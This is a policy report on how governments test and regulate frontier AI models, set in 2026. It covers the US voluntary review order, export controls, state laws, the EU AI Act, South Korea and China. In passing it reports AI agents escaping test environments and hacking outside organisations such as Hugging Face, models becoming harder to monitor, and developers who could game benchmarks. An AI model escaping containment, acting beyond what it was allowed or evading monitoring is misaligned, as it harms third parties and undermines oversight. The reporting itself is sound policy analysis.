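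Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This could matter for legislation because it gives the three departments now involved in AI a place to settle their disagreements, but the committee's stated purpose is to pursue AI's opportunities while managing it safely. The £500 million from the Budget, which is on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier testing. The announcement did not specify AISI's share.

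Burnham also set out principles for an international agreement, the proposed Manchester Compact, but he did not announce an AI bill. Khan said the next day that "Principles are not laws", and noted that a few weeks earlier the government had refused to commit to either an AI bill or an AI regulator, despite the manifesto. MPs called for statutory access to models in a report on 18 November, but the government had not changed its position by early December. Its next scheduled publication was a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, and AISI was due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

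## How the United States came to rely on voluntary review

Most of the companies that a British testing law would cover are American, so the US government could regulate them far more easily than the British government can. The largest developers were legally required to report their safety tests to the US government from early 2024 until President Trump ended the requirement in January 2025. His administration returned to the subject in the spring of 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview showed how well a model could hack, and chose a voluntary review.

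### Biden's reporting duty

President Biden created the reporting duty in an executive order of 30 October 2023. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so a developer could not avoid the duty by training its model to refuse such tasks.

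Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from intruders, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on the testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

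An interim rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report. Such a cluster running at full speed would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations, so the cluster rule let officials learn who could train a covered model before anyone had done so.

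The order could bind private companies because it relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The Act lets the president collect information from industry for national defence, and anyone who wilfully refuses to provide it can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics thought that applying a law about military supplies to AI models stretched it too far. No court had settled the question when the order was revoked.

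Biden's order required companies to report the results of their own safety tests, but it did not require them to run any or give the government a right to access the model. Under the interim wording, a company that had run no tests on biological weapons would have had no results to report. The reporting duty was continuous, however, and began when a company planned to train a model, which is earlier than most later proposals would begin. If the duty had still been in force in February 2026, and Mythos Preview was above the compute threshold, Anthropic would have had to keep the government informed about the model while only its own staff were using it.

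In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but it never issued a final version. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later he issued his own order, reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, telling officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's. The law firm Linklaters describes the repeal as a sign that the new administration wanted lighter regulation. Because the department had not finished its regulation, officials had no separate rule to repeal.

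### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration's testing body, the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, survived the repeal. In August 2024 it had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after release. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

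Much of the work continued under the new name. CAISI still tested American models under voluntary agreements, with more emphasis on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also compared Chinese models with American ones, beginning with DeepSeek's, which it could download without permission. One new task was to guard against what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This was unusual work for a laboratory, and any government planning a testing law would notice it.

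On 5 May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to share early versions of their models with CAISI for it to assess their capabilities and security before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026) called this one of the most significant expansions of government oversight of frontier AI to date. The agreements brought most of the leading American developers into the scheme, but the Commerce Secretary has the power to rename the centre, cut its staff or change what it tests.

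### The order that Trump did not sign

Within a month of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, White House officials were discussing a stronger step, whether the government should examine every new model before it reached the market. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), drawing on a New York Times report, described a possible executive order that would set up a working group of executives and officials to design the process, with a formal government review among the options. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them, which is close to what Trump eventually signed.

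The White House planned to sign an order on 21 May, with executives from several companies attending. Trump cancelled the event because he disliked the text. According to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026), he told reporters "We're leading China" and said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had raised concerns about the effect on the industry.

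The two versions differed most clearly in how long the government could examine a model. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the draft allowed 90 days and the final order about a month. Giving up about two months is a large concession for slower tests, such as laboratory studies in biology.

The timing strongly suggests that Mythos Preview was the cause. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) says the model partly inspired the abandoned draft. The final order also deals almost entirely with hacking, the ability that had made the model famous.

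### How the order of 2 June works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to build a review process, which has four steps.

1. The departments write a classified set of benchmarks for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
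2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can repair their own defences.

This threshold depends on what a model can do, so officials need access to the model to measure it, and before release only the developer can give them that access. A company could launch a model well above the threshold without ever approaching the government, and it would break no rule. The benchmarks also measure only cyber skills, so the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone grow a dangerous virus, although CAISI might still test it under its own agreements.

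The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could comply with the order by offering the government access for a single weekend, and the order does not require the developer to wait for the results. The period also ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, and partners had received it on the day of the announcement, the review could have started around 8 March at the earliest, when Anthropic's staff would already have been using the model for 12 days.

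The order gives the government no power to block a release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Companies do not have to share anything, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) emphasised.

Lawyers were still inclined to take the order seriously. Ropes & Gray (2026) called it voluntary in form but thought it built "significant institutional architecture", and Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), expected that participation might become an industry norm. CAISI had already been testing frontier models before release for the same administration for a year, which Ropes & Gray overlooked when it described the order as the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. The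 June order changed who led this work. It gives the main decision to the NSA, while NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is one of the bodies consulted. The NSA knows much more about real cyberattacks than a standards agency does, but it publishes much less.

### Export controls and the partner lists

Ten days after the administration signed a voluntary order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its best models. The company disputed the decision but had to take the models offline, according to Fortune (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the directive came three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use model of the same class as Mythos. The dispute was partly about a jailbreak that officials feared an adversary could exploit.

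This did not contradict the June order. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Years earlier, Congress had given the Commerce Department authority over exports of sensitive technology, so the department could act without a new statute or the president's order.

Export controls are a poor substitute for a testing law, though. They are meant to restrict foreigners' access, not to prevent a model from helping criminals in the United States. They also generally exempt material that anyone can obtain, so they would be of little use once a developer had published a model's weights. The department does not have to test a model before restricting it, or tell other developers what test result would have been acceptable. In June the United States also had a voluntary test, but it could not stop a release.

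Later that month, OpenAI told the government about its plans for a new model. At the government's request, it began with a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this voluntary, and it probably was in the sense that no official had ordered it, but OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose access to its foreign customers.

In July CNBC reported that the administration had gone further and was dictating which organisations could use the newest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report, which relied on two unnamed sources. Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. CNBC's sources said that both partner lists now needed government approval. The White House maintained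 that participation was voluntary.

The approvals reportedly went through a new programme called Gold Eagle, which Quartz (2026) describes as a clearinghouse with authority to decide which partners get new models. The June order created a clearinghouse, but its job was to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. A different part of the order has companies and the government choose partners together. If CNBC's sources are right, officials treated an invitation to collaborate as a power to veto. No public document confirms this, and a company that complied would have little reason to complain openly.

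### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later an official confirmed that the framework for the reviews was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Fortune (2026) reported that White House staff presented the framework on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The White House did not plan to publish the framework.

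According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework restricts employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, keeps the model in a high-security environment and requires detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, so no single agency is in charge. Axios could not establish which trusted partners would get early access or whether they could include foreign governments.

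The June order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold, with good reason. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an enemy could learn which skills worry the NSA. The order did not classify the framework itself, which is a procedure. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

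Keeping the framework secret mainly hurts those who were not at the meeting. A small developer cannot plan a launch around a review whose terms it has not seen, while its larger competitors have discussed those terms. Members of Congress cannot compare the framework with their own bills. The public cannot find out whether the government examined a particular model, or whether the developer changed anything as a result. On 10 September, more than five weeks after the official's confirmation, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

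### The September accord and the October task force

During the summer and early autumn, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models had reached systems outside their test environments. Trump responded on 29 September with two documents. One was an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026) but places no duties on developers.

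The other document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, two pages including signatures. The signatories were Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

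In some ways the accord is broader than the June order. It covers biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, and it applies during training, before a model is released. Many of that summer's incidents involved unreleased models. But the accord gives the government no role in the testing. The company hires its own auditor, and the accord sets no minimum standard for the auditor's access or for what must be published.

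The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A signatory that broke its promise could in theory face a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business statements, but phrases such as "robust internal controls" would be hard to prove false. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

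On 4 October he instead announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The announcement included a demand that companies report AI incidents. A developer that ignored the demand would break the law only if a statute already required it to report the incident, and Congress has passed no such statute for frontier AI.

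| Measure | Legal force on developers | Government tests before release? | Power to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Binding until January 2025, under the Defense Production Act | No, only reports of companies' own tests | No |
| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Voluntary | Yes, while the developer cooperates | No |
| Order on state AI laws, December 2025 | None | No | No |
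| Order of 2 June 2026 and August framework | Voluntary | Yes, for cyber skills, for up to 30 days | No |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Binding | No | Yes, for foreign access |
| Order on terminology, 29 September 2026 | None | No | No |
| Accord of 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | No, the company appoints an auditor | No |
| Task force, October 2026 | None without a statute behind its demands | No | No |

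### What the states require

As of December 2026, most of the American rules that developers must obey come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, and when they release a model, they must summarise their assessment of its catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employee whistleblowers.

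New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

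Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will be annual and begin in 2028.

None of the three state laws requires a developer to let a government test its model before release. California collects documents, New York will do the same more quickly, and Illinois will rely on private auditors. State governments would struggle to do more, since they have no equivalent of the NSA and no access to secret intelligence about weapons.

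California's law does affect testing indirectly, because a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promises in its framework to get an outside evaluation before each major release, it breaks state law by skipping one. The developer can avoid this by promising less, or by changing the framework and publishing its reasons. Even so, such a promise has more legal weight under California law than the one the same companies made at the White House.

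### The attempt to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without a federal law to replace them. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a clause in a budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI rules for several years, but the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December.

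Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the Federal Register published on 16 December. The order required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list the laws it considered most onerous, and states with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. Presidential advisers were to draft a federal statute that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

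Only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can pre-empt a state law, so Trump's executive order left California's law in force. To block a state law, the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with an existing federal one. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. That law covers decisions such as hiring and lending, so winning the case would not necessarily help the department challenge a requirement to publish a safety framework.

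The administration objects that developers should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. The worry is reasonable in general, but the three frontier laws are fairly similar, and the large companies they cover have the resources to send two states much the same incident report. The objection would also be stronger if the federal government offered a binding national standard in exchange.

### Why Congress has not passed a testing law

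Pre-emption is also the main obstacle in Congress. Many Republicans, and much of the industry, want a federal law chiefly because it could replace the state ones. Many Democrats will not give up the state laws for a weak federal standard, and some Republicans dislike taking power away from states. In June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte's office published a discussion draft of a compromise, the Great American AI Act, which combined audits and incident reports with a temporary override of certain state laws. The draft called for weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks, and the FRONTIER Act used the same standard a month later.

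The three leading proposals had all moved away from this bargain by early December. None would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's December article. That makes them easier for Democrats to support, but they lack what many Republicans and companies most wanted from a federal law.

These proposals are also at an early stage. The FRONTIER Act went to committee in July, and neither it nor the revised version is law. The MONITOR Act is a Democrat's proposal in a Senate that Republicans control. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, so Congress cannot vote on it until someone introduces it. The older Hawley–Blumenthal bill has sponsors from both parties but has not passed either chamber.

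Passing a bill is already difficult, and the president's attitude makes it harder. He could veto one, and the White House has repeatedly said it prefers cooperation. On the day of the September accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

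Voters do not seem to be the obstacle. The Straits Times reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. But a senator cannot tell from such a poll which of four bills to support, and few people base their vote on the issue. The industry's interest is much more concentrated. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not prove that the money changed any policy, but it would be surprising if the donors' views went unheard.

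Voluntary review may have made a statute seem less urgent. A member of Congress who asks why the government cannot see new models will hear that it already can, under the CAISI agreements and the August framework. Narayan gave British MPs a similar answer in July. The American answer is harder to assess because the framework is secret and nobody outside the process can count the models the government has reviewed or the developers that declined to take part.

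Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

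## What the EU, China, South Korea and Canada did

A Canadian AI bill lapsed in January 2025 because the parliamentary session ended before it passed. The American bills are about to lapse for much the same reason. The European Union and South Korea both passed laws and then delayed parts of them. China postponed a general AI law, but since 2023 it has required companies to have many chatbots assessed before releasing them to the public.

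### Canada's lapsed bill

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A company responsible for a "high-impact" AI system would have had to assess and reduce its risks. A minister who suspected a breach could have ordered an audit, or told the company to stop using a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill did not provide for an official test before release.

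It also left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so members of Parliament could not tell what they would be regulating. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed a list of covered uses and separate duties for general-purpose systems. By then the AI rules were stuck in committee with a disputed privacy reform, because the government had put both in one bill, C-27. In Britain, Peter Kyle's later plan to combine AI safety with copyright carried the same risk of delay.

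The committee had not finished its work on C-27 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced on 6 January 2025 that he would resign. The Governor General ended the session at his request, and the bill lapsed after two and a half years. Even if it had passed, the government had expected to need about two more years to write the regulations.

Canada still had a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, dating from September 2023, and a safety institute founded in November 2024. Neither gives the government a right to examine a model. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister in May 2025, said he would not bring back the old bill in full and wanted lighter rules. Canada has since proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

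### The EU's duties on developers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added those rules after ChatGPT became popular. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates.

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for models cover those with "systemic risk". *Article 51* of the Act applies this label to models with "high impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and nothing in the article limits it to raising the number, a limit the FRONTIER Act would place on American officials.

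*Article 55* requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from intruders. The evaluation is compulsory, but the developer carries it out. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties also apply to open-source models, and that a developer must notify the Commission while still developing the model.

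The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company that signs the code must send a report on the model, its risks and its safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, before putting the model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the company must also go through the risk process before a significant update. The code also asks for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. CSET thinks the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

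Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional, and Meta refused in July 2025. A company that does not sign must show the European Commission that it meets the same duties by other adequate means. Whether or not it signs, a company does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can test models itself, but it doesn't have to test any. Under Article 92, the AI Office "may" evaluate a model to judge whether the developer is complying, if the information it has collected is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. An evaluation of systemic risks would typically follow an alert from the Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

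If the European Commission decides to test a model, it can ask for extensive access. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lists source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The developer must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs of the testers' activity, which would stop the company from learning the test questions and training its next model on them.

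AISI and METR see only what a developer agrees to show them, whereas the Commission could fine a company that refused.

The Commission may also appoint outside experts to test models on its behalf. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it could count against some of the best-qualified candidates, since private evaluators have usually gained their expertise by working with developers.

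A bad result does not automatically stop a release, but *Article 93* lets the Commission request safeguards if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. Fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover, which is $300 million for a company with turnover of $10 billion.

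The July regulation lets the Commission use interim measures to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. If a company were about to release a model without testing its hacking ability, the Commission could plausibly order it to wait. If the company had run every test, reported alarming scores and added reasonable safeguards, it would be much harder to find a breach, however capable the model was. The EU can therefore block a release over a breach of the rules, but not solely because the model has a dangerous ability.

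### A year of duties without enforcement

The duties on developers applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, officials received information from developers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission says it still prefers these talks but may use its formal powers when they are not enough.

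When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI already had duties under the EU AI Act, but the Commission's powers to enforce them were still some days away. When those powers began, the evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

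The unit has to cover a wide range of dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists hacking, AI that escapes human control, manipulation of people, violations of basic rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear material. Few people are expert in more than one of these, so 36 staff could not examine every important model closely in the weeks before its launch.

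The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU took longer to get access to the models themselves. On 10 September, The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and that Brussels had been negotiating for access. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported a three-month delay. Britain's AISI, which has no legal power to demand access, had at least interim results on the same model by early July.

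This is some evidence for Narayan's view that expertise and good relations matter more than a statute, but it is not a strong test, because the Commission's power was less than six weeks old and the access came through negotiation. Mythos 5 had also gone to only a limited number of approved users. The Act applies to models that a developer puts on the EU market, so a company that keeps a model out of Europe may also keep it from the Commission's testers.

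It is also uncertain how the Act applies before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that this raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But *Article 55* requires developers to address systemic risks that may come from "the development" of a model, wording that would have little purpose if the duty began only at release.

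By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, Uuk reports. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three civil society groups and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results.

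### What the EU postponed

The EU postponed a large part of the AI Act in the summer of 2026, but not the rules for general-purpose models. The delay applies mainly to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, or as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards companies would use to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The lawmakers thought keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably. The Commission had first proposed tying the delay to the readiness of the standards. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but could arrive before the standards are ready.

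| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' duties on models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

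The law firm Cooley notes that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the main high-risk duties would have started. Companies that prepared early had spent money on rules that the law then delayed by 16 months, while those that waited were better off. If businesses come to expect such delays, the next deadline will be harder to enforce.

The EU wrote the duties first and left the technical details to standards bodies, which did not finish in time. A law requiring developers to pass official tests by a fixed date would face the same problem if the tests did not exist yet. The EU's rules for models avoided it partly because the code of practice was ready, though it came out in July 2025, less than a month before those rules took effect.

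### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act both supports and regulates the AI industry. It requires developers of the most capable systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. As in the EU, the developer does the assessment.

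A decree under the Act sets the compute threshold for its safety duties at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The duties apply only if a system also uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, officials said that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all these conditions, so the duties initially applied to no one.

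The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so that companies could adapt, and to hold off investigations except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations. This grace period runs until at least 22 January 2027. The fines it postpones are small, with a maximum of 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a developer that neglects its safety duties only if the developer disobeys an order to correct the problem.

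A leading AI company could easily afford such a fine. It might worry more about an order to suspend a service, which the ministry can issue if it finds a violation that threatens people's safety. South Korea has had an AI safety institute since November 2024, but the Act does not require developers to give the institute their models before release.

### China's assessment before launch

China moved much faster by using regulations instead of a new statute. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final version in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August, about four months after the draft. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a broader AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan.

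The rules require a security assessment and a filing for public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Officials interpret this phrase as covering most public chatbots. The company tests its own service or hires an outside body to do it, then sends the provincial branch of the CAC the report and other materials, such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Regulators review the file and can test the service themselves before the national office decides. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba, many of them about politics and President Xi Jinping.

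China's process is formally a filing, but a company cannot properly launch a covered service until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepts the filing, so in practice it works much like a licence. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year. Products built on a model that has already been through the process can usually use a simpler local registration.

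A technical document from February 2024 explains what the assessment should cover. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers eight kinds of violations of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state, separatism, damage to the country's image, terrorism and pornography. The other four groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

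The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the rest. It draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of permissible ones, which include questions about Chinese history and politics. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject.

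The training data must also pass a test. A company should not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. This rule is more intrusive than anything AISI can require, and it covers the model's development as well as the finished product.

Dangerous capabilities get much less attention. None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a network. The 2024 document told companies to watch for malware, biological and chemical weapons, and models that could deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no test for any of them. A 90% pass mark would be unsuitable for these dangers, because a company might tolerate 100 offensive answers in 1,000 but not 100 sets of workable instructions for a nerve agent.

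In September 2025 a Chinese national standards committee published the second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which discusses the dangers of loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons. The framework is only guidance, though, and does not add a capability test to China's filing process.

The filing rules also exempt research and internal use, as long as the company does not offer the service to the public in China. Because the rules regulate services, they do not clearly cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights for download. This is a large gap for foreign governments, since many Chinese models reach users abroad as downloadable weights.

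### Who has to wait for the government

Of these four, only China makes a company wait for a government decision before it opens a covered service to the public. That decision may rest partly on the government's own tests, which makes this a form of mandatory testing. But the tests mostly check what a chatbot will say, and political content is a large part of them. A model that could take over a company's network might pass if it gave acceptable answers about Taiwan. China's system is good evidence that a government can process hundreds of AI services before launch. Examining each one for dangerous capabilities would take far more time and skill than checking answers to 1,000 questions, so the system is only weak evidence that a government could do that.

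The EU requires tests for the dangers that worry AISI, and its officials can demand deeper access than AISI gets. Developers run the required tests and the Commission chooses whether to run its own, so the EU does not have mandatory government testing before release. South Korea's written rules are similar, but with a higher threshold and much smaller fines. Canada's bill, which did not pass, would not have required a government test.

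The EU is nonetheless the closest of the four to what the British MPs want. Its July regulation already defines model access in detail, which is one of the harder parts of a testing law to draft. To make testing mandatory, the EU would mainly have to replace "may" with "must" in Article 92, set a testing period before release, and hire many more than 36 people.

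## How American policy limits what Britain can legislate

Britain could copy the EU's rules on model access in its own law. But most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies, and twice in 2026 the US government cut off British access to some of them. Ministers fear that a testing law would make this worse. AISI might lose its early access to new models, British customers might lose access to the finished products, or trade and investment might suffer. The evidence is much better for some of these fears than for others.

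### The export ban of June 2026

The export controls of 12 June barred Anthropic from giving Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign national, which made the company take both models offline for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees. It also covered cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

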